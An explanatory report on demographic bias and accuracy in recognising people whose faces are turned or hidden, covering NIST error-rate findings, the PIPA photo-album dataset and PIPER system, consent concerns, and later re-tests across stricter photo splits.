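# Bias in recognising people from faces, bodies and context when the face is turned away or partly hidden

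## How a computer recognises a person and how its errors are counted

Person recognition is the use of computers to work out who appears in an image, or whether two images show the same person. Most systems use the face. They unlock phones, check travellers at airport gates and sort family photographs, and police forces use them to identify strangers in security camera footage. They all work best with a clear picture of someone looking straight into the lens, as in a passport photograph. In most other photographs, people turn away, wear masks and hats, or stand behind one another or half outside the frame, so the system has only part of a face to work with, or none.

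In a picnic photo, Anna faces the camera, Ben stands in profile and Carla has her back turned. A recognition system can use both of Anna's eyes, her nose, her mouth and the outline of her face. It can use only one of Ben's eyes, half his mouth, an ear and the line of his nose. Carla's face is not visible, so a system that works only on faces will miss her. Identifying her requires other cues (sources of information about identity), such as her hair, her body shape, her coat, the friends beside her and the place. A video can also show her gait, the way she walks. Person re-identification means matching the same person across cameras or times, usually from the whole body and without a name.

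Pose and occlusion make Ben and Carla difficult to recognise. Pose is the direction the head or body points relative to the camera. Occlusion means that part of a person is hidden by a mask, hair, a hat, another person or the edge of the picture.

### From photograph to candidate list

A face recognition system first detects the region of the image that contains a face. It then aligns the face by rotating and scaling that region so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in roughly standard positions. A neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that images of the same person lie close together and images of different people far apart.

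The network contains no record of Anna or Ben. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) stress this point in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers train the network on many images labelled by identity, and afterwards it can extract identity information from faces that were never in the training data. Recognition happens only when the system compares two embeddings and computes a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the system reports a possible match.

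A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two images show the same person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores as probabilities, and notes that developers choose their own scales, some running from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. A threshold therefore has meaning only for a particular algorithm, and often only for one version of it. Some British police forces run live cameras at a threshold of 0.6, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, but the number alone does not show whether that is strict or lax.

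The same technology is used for verification and identification. Verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with the one face it has stored. Identification is used to find out who someone is. The system compares a probe image, the photograph of an unknown person, with a reference database, the stored images of known people. In the simplest design, it computes a score for every entry and sorts the entries by score to produce a candidate list. The operator can set the system to return either a fixed number of the best candidates, however low their scores, or only those above the threshold, in which case the list can be empty.

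Identification is closed-set when the database holds everyone who appears in the probe images. Some entry is always right, so only the ranking matters. A family album in which somebody has already labelled every member comes close to this. In open-set identification, such as a police search with a face from a doorbell camera, the person may not be in the database, so there is sometimes no correct match. This is harder because the system has to give every entry a low score when the person is a stranger. Good results on a closed set do not show that it can do this.

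Ben's profile makes several of these steps harder. With one eye out of sight, alignment has fewer landmarks to work from. The network then receives only part of the information in a frontal view, in an unfamiliar arrangement. The system usually has to compare this profile with a frontal reference photograph, so Ben's two embeddings are further apart than two frontal ones would be, and the score of the true match falls. A mask or a fringe removes information in a similar way.

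How far accuracy falls when the head is turned depends heavily on the algorithm. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the state of the technology, Grother (2026) describes a "capture envelope" within which recognition should work: about 5 degrees of turn to the side, 5 degrees up or down and 8 degrees of tilt. Current algorithms can work far outside this range. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. A 2014 photograph with his head turned 90 degrees returned the right entry in first place with a high score. With other pictures, the right entry fell outside the first 50 candidates or came first with only a weak score. A test on one man's face can't establish an accuracy rate, but it shows that recognition from a profile is possible.

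The same talk also reports, less expectedly, that false matches increase along with missed matches as the head turns. Very small images have a similar effect. A face of 32 by 24 pixels scored high when compared with a larger image of a different person. A plausible reason is that the embedding of a poor image holds less information about the person and more about the kind of image, so two strangers in bad photographs get similar embeddings. Turning the face therefore usually lowers the score of the true match, but does not reliably lower the scores of wrong ones.

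### The error rates

A false match is an error in which the system treats two people as the same person. To measure the false match rate in verification, testers compare many pairs of images of different people and calculate the share that reach the threshold. A false non-match is the opposite error, in which the system treats one person as two different people. The false non-match rate in verification is the share of same-person pairs that do not reach the threshold.

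Identification needs its own measures, because each search involves many comparisons at once. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of British police software, defines the two that matter most:

- The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. It depends on the length of the candidate list, the size of the database and the threshold.
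- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that nevertheless return someone above the threshold.

If the operator sets no threshold, the second rate is always 100%, because every search for someone who is not in the database returns a full list of wrong people. Only a human reviewer can then reject them.

Failure to extract occurs when the software cannot obtain a usable face from the image. For Carla this happens every time. It matters for turned and covered faces in general, because if testers leave out these images without reporting it, the computed error rates will make the system look better than its users find it.

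Very small false match rates can still produce a steady supply of false matches. If an algorithm compares the probe image separately with each of N people, and each comparison has a false match rate of FMR, then the false positive identification rate is

1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Grother works this through for a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 will match somebody on the list. With 10,000 visitors a day, that makes five false alarms daily. Some algorithms do not follow this formula, because they adjust scores to the database or search it by shortcuts, and testers have to measure those directly.

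### A worked example with invented numbers

In this invented example, a system scores pairs of images from 0 to 1. Two frontal images of the same person score about 0.95, and a side view and a frontal image of the same person score about 0.82. The operator runs 2,000 searches for each of two groups, A and B. In 1,000 of each group's searches, the person is in the reference database, and 800 of those probe images are frontal and 200 are side views. In the other 1,000, the person is not in the database, so the right result is an empty list.

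| Threshold | Group | In the database: right person returned | Not in the database: someone returned anyway | Right outcome over all 2,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | 800 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.9 | B | 800 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.8 | A | 960 of 1,000 | 5 of 1,000 | 97.75% |
| 0.8 | B | 995 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 | 97.75% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the system identifies every frontal face, misses every side view and makes no false matches. An operator who wants to recognise the side views will lower the threshold to 0.8. The system then identifies most of them, but it also makes false matches, linking people who are not in the database to someone else's record. This happens to 0.5% of such people in group A and 4% in group B, eight times the rate.

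Overall accuracy at 0.8, shown in the last column, is identical for the two groups, so reporting only that figure would make the system look fair. Group A has 40 misses and 5 false matches, while group B has 5 misses and 40 false matches, so each group has 45 errors. Scores in group B run higher for both true and false pairs, which makes the same threshold laxer for B than for A. Grother and colleagues cite work from the Florida Institute of Technology that found this pattern in US police photographs, where four algorithms gave African Americans more false positives and fewer false negatives than white people.

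NIST points out that a system usually cannot apply a separate threshold to each group, because it cannot adjust itself to who is in the probe image. It recommends choosing the single threshold that keeps false positives down for the worst-affected group. In the example, that would push the threshold back up towards 0.9, and the system would miss more side views in both groups. This approach loses few correct matches with frontal portraits but can lose most of them with partial faces. The trade-off also occurs in real systems. In the software behind the British police database, the National Physical Laboratory found no false positives at 0.9 and clearly unequal rates at 0.8.

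### Who bears which error

"Bias" has different meanings in statistics, sociology and engineering, so NIST prefers the term "demographic differential", which means a difference in an error rate between groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity or skin tone. From here on, this report uses "bias" in that sense and always in reference to a particular error rate, because a group can have a worse rate than other groups for one type of error and a better rate for the other.

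Who is harmed by an error depends on how the system is used. If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner has to try again, but if it accepts somebody else, an intruder gets in. When police search a database after a crime, a false match puts an innocent person from the reference database on a candidate list, and doesn't directly affect the unknown person in the probe image. Live cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, so a false match harms the passer-by, whom an officer or guard may stop. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition this way in its US stores. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that staff confronted customers and sometimes banned them because of false matches, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

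A false non-match can help an offender avoid investigation, which harms the victim and the public. But the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) describes how police also use the technology to find missing people and identify the dead. In those searches, a group with more false non-matches gets less help.

The number of people harmed depends on three quantities, which NIST multiplies together: how many people of each group are searched for, how often the algorithm confuses members of that group, and how many of them are in the database. NIST's hypothetical example has a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of one in 100,000 among women and one in 10 million among men. About 20% of searches for women who are not in the database wrongly return someone, against 0.8% for men. A police force that searched for one group more often than another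 would also create an imbalance, even if the algorithm's error rates were the same for both.

### From Gender Shades to the current figures

Much of the public discussion of bias in face recognition goes back to *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. The study used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and labelled each person's skin on a six-step scale from dermatology. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The companies were fairly criticised for this, but the test did not involve identifying anyone. Sex classification sorts a single image into one of two classes, while identification compares images with each other, so a system that classifies sex badly can still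 identify people well. The portraits also had nearly the same pose, so the figures do not directly apply to turned faces.

To measure the equivalent effects in recognition itself, Grother and colleagues at NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from US police photographs, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by factors of less than 3. On the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most frequent for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least frequent for East European ones. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data was a cause. In verification, women had two to five times as many false positives as men.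 Children and old people also had more false positives than middle-aged people. A few identification algorithms showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so the problem was not inherent in the technology.

That pattern has held. For results it explained in December 2025, NIST searched application photographs against border photographs of about 350,000 adults. It set each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who were not in the database returned someone. With one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times as high, or about 40% of searches. With another, no group had more than three times the rate of East European women. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, so searches for East Asian women had more chances of a false match. That accounts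 for a factor of a little over three, and the algorithm accounts for most of the gap.

One-to-one comparisons show the same spread. Grother reports that a 2023 algorithm at a fixed threshold made about one false match in 16,000 comparisons among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. NIST judges that overall the leading algorithms are very accurate and increasingly able to handle poor images, that some developers have dealt with the differences between groups since 2019, and that most algorithms still distribute their errors unevenly. Buyers would do well to ask about the particular algorithm in a system, since an industry average gives little indication of whether its error rates differ between groups by a factor of 3 or of 200.

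All these false positive figures come from searches or comparisons that used good frontal portraits as probe images. The 2019 report used no images from the internet or surveillance video. Critics have complained that the portraits are too clean. NIST replies that false positives differ between groups even in clean images, because they come from training and from how similar the algorithm rates different people's faces. False negatives, by contrast, depend heavily on the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes two ways a photograph can disadvantage a group. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for very tall or very short people captures their faces at an angle, so the pose itself produces the difference in error rates.

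The 2019 data illustrate the effect of image quality. In police photographs, taken with a standard set-up designed to suit all skin tones, Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In border photographs, which are taken more hastily, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher false negative rates. For false positives, poor photographs may widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the algorithm, and NIST considers this effect not yet fully characterised.

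## PIPER: a system that recognises people in photo albums without a frontal face

The figures so far come from searches with good frontal portraits, which private albums often lack. *Beyond Frontal Faces* (Zhang, Paluri and colleagues, 2015) found that only 52% of the people in albums from the photo-sharing site Flickr had a frontal face sharp enough for a face recogniser. Large-scale research on recognising the other 48% starts with this paper, by Ning Zhang, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and four co-authors then at Facebook's AI laboratory. They built a dataset, People In Photo Albums (PIPA), and a system, Pose Invariant Person Recognition (PIPER), which combines a face recogniser with classifiers for the whole body and for many parts of it.

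The closest earlier dataset, the Gallagher Collection, had 32 people and labels only for frontal faces. Researchers in person re-identification had other collections, but those were mostly low-resolution video of pedestrians. The follow-up paper *Person Recognition in Personal Photo Collections* (2015), by Oh, Benenson and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, describes PIPA as the first dataset they knew of with identity labels for people seen from behind.

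### The photographs

PIPA contains 37,107 photographs from 1,438 public albums uploaded by 111 Flickr users. The photographs show 2,356 people, called identities, in 63,188 instances. An instance is one appearance of a person in one photograph, so each person appears about 27 times on average. The labels give each person a number instead of a name.

Zhang and colleagues downloaded thousands of albums and had annotators throw out those with landscapes, flowers or few recurring people. In each remaining album, the annotators drew a box around the head of everyone who appeared at least twice, using one colour per person. If something hid the head, they drew the box where the head had to be, even if that was partly or wholly outside the picture. In a crowd, they marked no more than ten people. Carla, with her back to the camera at the picnic, would get a box around the back of her head in the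 same colour as in the photos where she faces the camera.

The same person may appear in several of an uploader's albums, so the annotators compared each uploader's albums and merged the labels of anyone they recognised in more than one. They did not compare albums from different uploaders because there were too many.

Some people appeared far more often than others, one of them 2,928 times. To stop a few faces from dominating, the team kept at most 99 randomly chosen instances per person and moved the rest, 11,437 instances of 54 people, into a leftover set. It also dropped people with fewer than ten instances. What remained went into three sets:

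| Set | People | Instances | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,409 | 29,223 | teaching the neural networks to tell people apart |
| Validation | 366 | 9,642 | deciding how much weight each classifier gets |
| Test | 581 | 12,886 | measuring accuracy |

All photographs from one uploader went into the same set. Otherwise the networks could have learned to identify someone by a jacket that appeared in both the training and test photographs.

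The selection makes the problem somewhat easier than it would be in a real album. Annotators marked only people they could recognise from one photograph to the next, so the dataset excludes the hardest appearances. It also excludes people who appear only once.

### From body parts to a name

PIPER's basic tool is the poselet, which Lubomir Bourdev, one of the Facebook authors, helped develop in 2009. A poselet is a detector for one common pattern of pose, such as a hand next to a hip, a head and shoulders from behind, or the legs of someone walking sideways. A frontal face detector is a special case of a poselet. A poselet on its own cannot identify the person whose pose it detects.

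Zhang and colleagues added identification by training a separate neural network for each poselet, using only the image patches which that poselet cuts out. The network for heads seen from behind compares Carla's hair and collar with other heads seen from behind, without having to relate them to her passport photograph. No single part is as informative as a clear face, but many weak clues can add up. The team started with 150 poselets and kept the 107 that trained well.

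Two final classifiers bring the total to 109. One uses the whole body, in a rectangle that the software estimates from the position and size of the head. The other uses DeepFace, Facebook's face recogniser, which turns a face into an embedding of 256 numbers. According to Oh and colleagues, Facebook had trained DeepFace on 4.4 million faces of about 4,000 people from a private collection.

For the picnic photograph, PIPER would work like this:

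1. It runs the poselets over the picture and assigns each detection to one of the marked heads. When people stand close together, it chooses the assignment that works best for the whole picture, preferring confident detections that overlap well with the marked person. Ben's profile sets off one group of poselets and Carla's back another.
2. It crops the patch for each detection and passes it to the network for that poselet, which turns the patch into a long list of numbers. All these networks have the same design, AlexNet, which other researchers had published in 2012 for recognising objects. Zhang and colleagues took a version trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled object photographs, and trained it further on the people in PIPA's training set.
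3. A support vector machine, a simple method for separating classes, turns each list into a probability for every known person. It learns these people from labelled photographs in the reference database.
4. PIPER adds up the probabilities and returns the person with the highest total.

The total for a candidate y, given the image data X, is

s(X, y) = Σ w_i P_i(y|X)

where P_i(y|X) is the probability that classifier i gives to candidate y, and w_i is the weight of that classifier. A classifier that is often right gets a large weight, and one that adds little gets a small one.

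The team learned the weights from the validation set. For every instance in it and every possible identity, they recorded the probabilities from all the classifiers and whether the identity was correct. Each instance therefore supplied one correct combination and several hundred wrong ones. Another support vector machine then found the weights that best separated correct from wrong. PIPER uses the same weights for every person and photograph.

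Zhang and colleagues found that a simpler design, which joined the numbers from all the parts into one long list and trained a single classifier on it, did not work well. Oh and colleagues put the list's length at roughly 4,096 × 108, or more than 440,000 numbers, and the test provides only about 11 labelled photographs per person. With so many numbers and so few examples, a classifier learns incidental details of individual photographs.

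### Sparsity filling

Most poselets contribute nothing in most photographs. Some respond to half of the instances, others to as few as 5%. Training examples can also be missing. If none of Carla's labelled photographs shows her in profile, the classifier for profiles has no examples of her and can only choose among other people.

PIPER fills these gaps using the whole-body classifier, which covers every instance and every person. Zhang and colleagues call this sparsity filling. Zeros would be misleading, because the gaps depend on how somebody stood and have almost nothing to do with who it was. A zero for Carla would count as evidence against her when there is no evidence.

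If a part does not respond to a photograph, PIPER uses the whole-body probabilities P_0 in its place. If the part responds but has training examples only for a subset F_i of the people, PIPER mixes the two:

P_i(y|X) = P(y ∈ F_i) × P̂_i(y|X) + P(y ∉ F_i) × P_0(y|X)

P̂_i is the part's own prediction, which is zero for anyone outside F_i. P(y ∈ F_i) is the probability that the person in the photograph belongs to F_i, which PIPER calculates by adding up the whole-body probabilities of everyone in F_i.

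In an invented example, the whole-body classifier gives Anna 0.5, Ben 0.3 and Carla 0.2. A part with training examples of Anna and Ben only gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The chance that the person is Anna or Ben is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for somebody the part does not cover. The filled values are:

- Anna: 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.30
- Ben: 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66
- Carla: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

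They add up to 1, and the part classifier still gives Ben the highest probability. The benefit is easier to see in a second photograph, which shows Carla and for which the whole-body classifier gives her a fairly high probability. In this example, the part classifier gives the same output as before, and both classifiers have equal weight.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-body classifier | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
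| Part, before filling | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Part, after filling | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Average without filling | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0.40 |
| Average with filling | 0.115 | 0.165 | 0.72 |

Filling changes PIPER's answer from Ben to Carla. Without it, PIPER would choose Ben because of a part that could never have identified Carla.

The formula still scores Carla a little too low. In the first example, the part has no information about her, so the ordinary rules of probability would leave her at 0.20 and divide the other 0.80 between Anna and Ben. The formula instead multiplies by 0.2 twice, which gives her 0.04. A person whose labelled photographs cover few poses therefore loses some of her score whenever an uncovered part responds. This will usually affect people with few photographs in the album. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how much this matters, but filling raised overall accuracy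 on the test set from 75.35% to 83.05%.

### How often PIPER was right

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues divided the photographs of the 581 test people into two halves. One half, with 6,442 labelled instances, served as the reference database, and the other supplied the probe images. They swapped the halves and averaged the results. Random guessing would be right 0.17% of the time.

DeepFace alone identified 46.66% of the probe images correctly. At the time, it was among the best systems on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test with photographs from the web. Ingram (2015) reported in *Facebook's new algorithm can recognize you even if your face is hidden* that Facebook was advertising 98% accuracy for its face recognition. In the albums, DeepFace got no usable face from 48% of the instances, which the researchers scored as random guesses. Excluding those instances, its accuracy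 was 89.3%.

AlexNet, a general-purpose object network trained on ImageNet, did better than DeepFace without any training on PIPA, reaching 56.07% when given the whole-body rectangle. Further training on PIPA raised this to 67.60%. The full PIPER system reached 83.05%.

| System | All probe images | Usable frontal face (52%) | No usable frontal face (48%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 46.66% | 89.3% | 0.17% |
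| Whole-body classifier | 67.60% | 70.6% | 64.3% |
| PIPER | 83.05% | 93.4% | 71.8% |

The overall figure is the average of the two right-hand columns, weighted by the share of images in each. For PIPER, 0.52 × 93.4 + 0.48 × 71.8 comes to 83.0, and the small remainder is rounding. PIPER got about 17 of every 100 probe images wrong, and between 13 and 14 of those had no usable frontal face. On an album with a higher proportion of turned heads than PIPA, PIPER would have a lower overall accuracy even if its accuracy on each kind of picture stayed the same.

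Much of the press missed this distinction in June 2015. The Journal's *Facebook can recognise you in photos* reported a success rate of 83% "even when their faces aren't visible", but the rate for images without a usable frontal face was 71.8%. Zhang and colleagues counted a face as usable if DeepFace could process it, so the remaining 48% will include profiles and small or blurred faces as well as backs of heads. They give no separate result for people like Carla, whose face is not in the picture at all, and accuracy for them may well be lower.

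When no face was usable, the whole-body classifier alone was right 64.3% of the time, so the other components added only 7.5 points. The researchers also removed each component in turn. Accuracy fell to 79.95% without the poselets, 78.79% without DeepFace and 78.08% without the whole-body classifier. Removing the whole-body classifier also removed the source for PIPER's sparsity filling, which may explain part of that drop. Removing any one component, including the face recogniser, lowered accuracy by no more than five points. Hair, clothes, build and face evidently carry much of the same information.

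The poselets helped most clearly where the whole-body rectangle was unreliable. In a close-up, most of the body lies outside the frame, so the rectangle contains the wrong things. When somebody bends or lies down, the rectangle may cover the background or the next person. The whole-body classifier also confused people who had the same clothes and a similar pose. The paper shows examples of each problem where the full system identified the person correctly.

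Body cues also helped with clear faces, where PIPER raised accuracy from DeepFace's 89.3% to 93.4%, removing more than a third of the errors.

PIPER's accuracy depended heavily on the number of labelled photographs per person. It was 83% with about 11, but with only one, PIPER identified 28.1% of the remaining photographs correctly. That is far above chance for 581 people, but an album owner who labelled each person once would find most of the suggestions wrong.

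Zhang and colleagues also tested PIPER on people for whom it had no labels. They scored each test instance by its resemblance to each of the 366 people in the validation set, used those scores as an embedding, and looked for the closest other instance. That instance showed the same person in 64% of cases, against 50% for the whole-body network alone. Photo software needs this ability to group pictures of the same person before anyone has typed in a name.

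All these results come from a test that was easier than recognising people in an ordinary album. The annotators had already marked the heads, so PIPER did not have to find Carla before naming her. The test was also closed-set, and PIPER had no threshold for rejecting a match, so it would have matched even a stranger to one of the 581 people. Oh and colleagues later re-examined the test and found that many probe images had a nearly identical image in the reference database.

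### No results by sex, age or skin tone

Zhang and colleagues do not report PIPER's accuracy separately for men and women, age groups or skin tones, and readers cannot calculate it from the published results. It is therefore unknown whether PIPER's accuracy differed between demographic groups.

The paper also does not report which people PIPER mistook others for. If PIPER had tended to assign unclear pictures to people from one group, its accuracy figures would not show it.

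Those figures also weight each photograph equally, whereas a study of fairness would ideally weight each person equally. A person with 99 instances in the test set has about ten times the influence of a person with ten. People with few photographs give PIPER the least to learn from and also contribute least to its score.

PIPER may have made more errors on some people than on others, though no one has tested this. The head poselets get less information from a woman who covers her hair than from a woman with conspicuous curls, and the fixed weights do not adjust for that. Zhang and colleagues note that clothing is a poor guide at sports and military events, where everybody dresses alike. In Exposing.ai, a project that traces the origins and uses of face datasets, Harvey and LaPlace (2021) found thousands of images in the dataset with Flickr tags such as "Military" and "ArmedForces", so it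 may include many such scenes.

Oh and colleagues later added some of the missing labels. Their project page has labels for age in five classes, gender, glasses, hair colour and hair length. The annotators judged these by eye, so "female" means "female looking". They did not record skin tone. The labels cover the 1,775 people in the training and validation sets but not the 581 in the test set. Oh and colleagues used the labels to train a better recogniser but did not compare error rates between groups.

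Better labels would solve only part of the problem, because the people in PIPA come from so few uploaders' albums. The paper does not give the number of uploaders in the test set, but a quarter of the 111 would be about 28. People in one uploader's albums are often relatives or friends, who tend to be similar in age and ethnicity and to be photographed with the same cameras, in the same rooms and on the same occasions. If PIPER did worse on older women in such a test, the cause might be their age and sex, or it might be that two uploaders with many older relatives took dark, blurry pictures. Separating these explanations would require many more uploaders.

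### Consent and later use

Every photograph in PIPA carried a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse a picture if they credit its author. The licence covers copyright but is not evidence that the people in the picture agreed to anything, and a guest at a wedding usually has no say in how the photographer licenses the album. Zhang and colleagues credit the photographs they print, but do not describe asking uploaders or the people pictured for permission to use the photographs in recognition research. Harvey and LaPlace point out that the dataset contains many images of children, family dinners and weddings.

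Citi FM's *Facebook can recognise you without your face* (2015) reported BBC Newsbeat's understanding that Facebook had no immediate plans to use the method on its site. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, suggested that the software could protect privacy by telling people when somebody else posted a picture of them, even with the face hidden. Ingram, who reported the idea, added that police or insurers could use the software to follow people.

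Other researchers soon used the photographs for purposes that neither the uploaders nor their guests are likely to have foreseen. *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016) used them to study the privacy risk by testing how well a system can recognise people in social media photographs when their faces are hidden. For *A Domain Based Approach to Social Relation Recognition* (2017), annotators labelled how pairs of people in PIPA were related, for example as grandmother and grandchild or as colleagues.

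Harvey and LaPlace also list users connected with surveillance and the military, including researchers affiliated with the Chinese surveillance company SenseTime and a project whose lead author worked partly at China's National University of Defense Technology. That project, *Understanding Humans in Crowded Scenes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018), used pictures from web searches and existing datasets to train a system to outline each person's limbs, clothes and accessories. The system does not identify people, but the paper names video surveillance and person re-identification among the possible applications.

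Berkeley had stopped distributing PIPA by January 2020, according to Harvey and LaPlace, who give no reason. The Max Planck Institute was still offering it as a free download, but those links later failed too. In *PIPA dataset*, one of the Max Planck researchers, posting on GitHub as coallaoh, describes discovering after a request for the data that "the dataset is gone".

The photographs can still be downloaded, though some are now missing from Flickr. The same GitHub page lists each picture's Flickr number, the position of each head and the number of the person it belongs to, and supplies a program for downloading the images again. An uploader who deletes an album therefore keeps it out of new copies of the dataset, but cannot remove it from copies that laboratories already hold. A guest in the pictures needs the uploader's help even to keep them out of new copies. Harvey, in *Creative Commons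 Biometrics*, describes a search engine that lets Flickr users check whether their photographs ended up in such datasets. Research with PIPA has continued. *From a Social Cognitive Perspective* (2024) still treats it as one of the two standard benchmarks for guessing the relationship between two people in a picture.

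## The photo album results re-tested on different days and in different clothes

PIPER reached 83.05% accuracy in a test whose labelled and unlabelled photographs were often taken on the same afternoon. If Carla wears her red coat in both, a system can recognise her by the coat. To measure how much accuracy remains once people have changed their clothes, Oh and colleagues repeated the PIPA test in a 2015 paper, dividing the photographs in stricter ways. They extended the paper in 2017 and 2018.

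### Four ways of dividing the photographs

As in the PIPER test, each version has a labelled half and a probe half. The versions differ in the rule for deciding which photograph goes into which half. Researchers call each division a split.

- The Original split is the one Zhang and colleagues used. It often separates pictures that somebody took one after the other.
- The Album split keeps albums together, so that a person's labelled and unlabelled pictures mostly come from different albums. A few albums still straddle the two halves to keep them equal in size, and Flickr users do not always make one album per event.
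- The Time split puts a person's oldest photographs in one half and the newest in the other. It relies on the date stored with each picture, which is often wrong or missing.
- The Day split is the strictest. The researchers went through the pictures by eye, looking for firm evidence of a different date, such as another season or continent, or for a visible change of hairstyle, make-up or clothing. They dropped everyone they could not divide this way, and everyone with four or fewer pictures in the smaller half.

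To show how easy the Original split is, Oh and colleagues tried a method with no learning. They shrank each head to 40 by 40 pixels, blurred it, and chose the person whose labelled picture had the most similar pixel colours. This method can only work if the database holds a nearly identical picture. On the test set, it was right for 33.77% of the probe images in the Original split, 27.19% in Album, 16.91% in Time and 6.78% in Day.

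The Day split should in some ways be easier than the Original split, because it has 199 test people to choose from instead of 581, and slightly more labelled photographs of each person, about 12 instead of 11. Always naming the most frequent person would be right 1.97% of the time on the Day split and 0.78% on the Original. Any fall in accuracy from the Original split to the Day split happens despite these advantages. However, the Day split probably contains more of the uploaders' close friends and family, because it cannot include someone who appears only at a single wedding.

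### What each region contributes

PIPER used 107 poselets to find body parts. Oh and colleagues replaced them with five image regions: the face, the head including the hair, the upper body, the whole body and the scene (the entire photograph). They calculated the body rectangles from the head box alone. The whole-body rectangle, for instance, is three heads wide and six heads high, so it fits badly when somebody is lying down. A separate AlexNet for each region turns it into a list of 4,096 numbers. The system joins these lists end to end and trains a simple classifier for each known person.

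This crude method scored 83.36% on the Original test split using the head and whole body together, slightly more than PIPER, and it needed no face recogniser or pose detection. Its list of numbers was about a fiftieth as long as PIPER's.

On the validation set, also with the Original split, accuracy from a single region was 84.76% for the upper body, 83.88% for the head, 80.81% for the whole body, 74.45% for the face and 27.06% for the scene. The head did better than the face because it includes the hair and a little of the background. The whole body did worse than the upper body because legs are often out of the picture or behind something. Combining the face, head and both body regions gave 91.14%, and adding the scene raised that only to 91.16%.

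On these figures, recognition is slightly more accurate from the torso than from the head, but that ranking depends on everyone wearing the same clothes in both halves.

### From the Original split to the Day split

The central result comes from the test set. In the table, DeepID2+ is a dedicated face recogniser that its developers trained on about 290,000 faces of 12,000 people. Naeil, the researchers' 2015 system, combines the five regions with twelve further cues from networks trained on extra face collections or on traits such as age. Naeil2, from the extended paper, adds DeepID2+ to Naeil.

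| Test accuracy | Original | Album | Time | Day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 69.63% | 59.29% | 44.92% | 20.38% |
| Head | 76.42% | 67.48% | 57.05% | 36.48% |
| DeepID2+ (face) | 68.06% | 65.49% | 60.69% | 61.49% |
| Naeil | 86.78% | 78.72% | 69.29% | 46.54% |
| Naeil2 | 90.42% | 86.30% | 80.74% | 70.58% |

Between the Original and Day splits, accuracy falls by 49 percentage points for the whole body, 40 for the head, and fewer than 7 for the face recogniser, DeepID2+. DeepID2+ is the least accurate of the three on the Original split, partly because it gets no usable face from about 17% of the instances in PIPA, but it is by far the most accurate on the Day split. Its accuracy rises slightly from the Time split to the Day split, probably because the Day split has fewer people to choose from.

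Accuracy from the head region fell steeply even though that region contains the face, most likely because a network trained on PIPA's roughly 29,000 instances had learned to use hair, hats and background at least as much as facial features.

The paper reports 70.58% for naeil2 on the Day split of both the test and validation sets. Two different groups of people could produce the same figure to two decimals, but the match may be a copying error.

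Clothing is a good cue as long as people keep wearing the same clothes. *Pose-Aware Person Recognition* (Kumar, Namboodiri and colleagues, 2017) tested this cue on football footage and a film. In television footage of the 2014 World Cup final, the system was right only about 20% of the time overall, because the images were blurred and many players had their backs turned. It was close to 100% accurate for the two goalkeepers and the referee, who each wore something nobody else did, but it tended to confuse the other players with their teammates. For the film *Hannah and Her Sisters*, the labelled pictures came from the actors' online profiles and showed them in completely different clothes. The upper body alone identified 16.49% of appearances, compared with 27.52% for the head. The same limit applies to surveillance video when people change clothes between recordings.

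Accuracy falls even more steeply when no face can be detected. Oh and colleagues ran a face detector over the photographs and reported separately on the 32% of instances where it found no face, mostly people seen from behind or with something in front of them. Naeil2 identified about 80% of these on the Original split and about 20% on the Day split. PIPER's 71.8% for pictures without a usable face also comes from the Original split, so similar accuracy should not be expected on photographs taken on another day.

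Accuracy also depends on the number of labelled photographs. With one per person, naeil2's accuracy was about 67% on the Original split, compared with 28.1% for PIPER, but only about 35% on the Day split.

Real albums also contain strangers. In an open-set test, Oh and colleagues gave naeil a threshold and ran it on every face the detector found, including bystanders and patches that were not faces. They set the threshold so that, on average, naeil wrongly gave a known person's name to one bystander or patch per photograph. It then identified 76.25% of the known people on the Original split and 25.29% on the Day split. With no threshold and no strangers, it had identified 87.74% and 46.67% on the same kind of detected faces.

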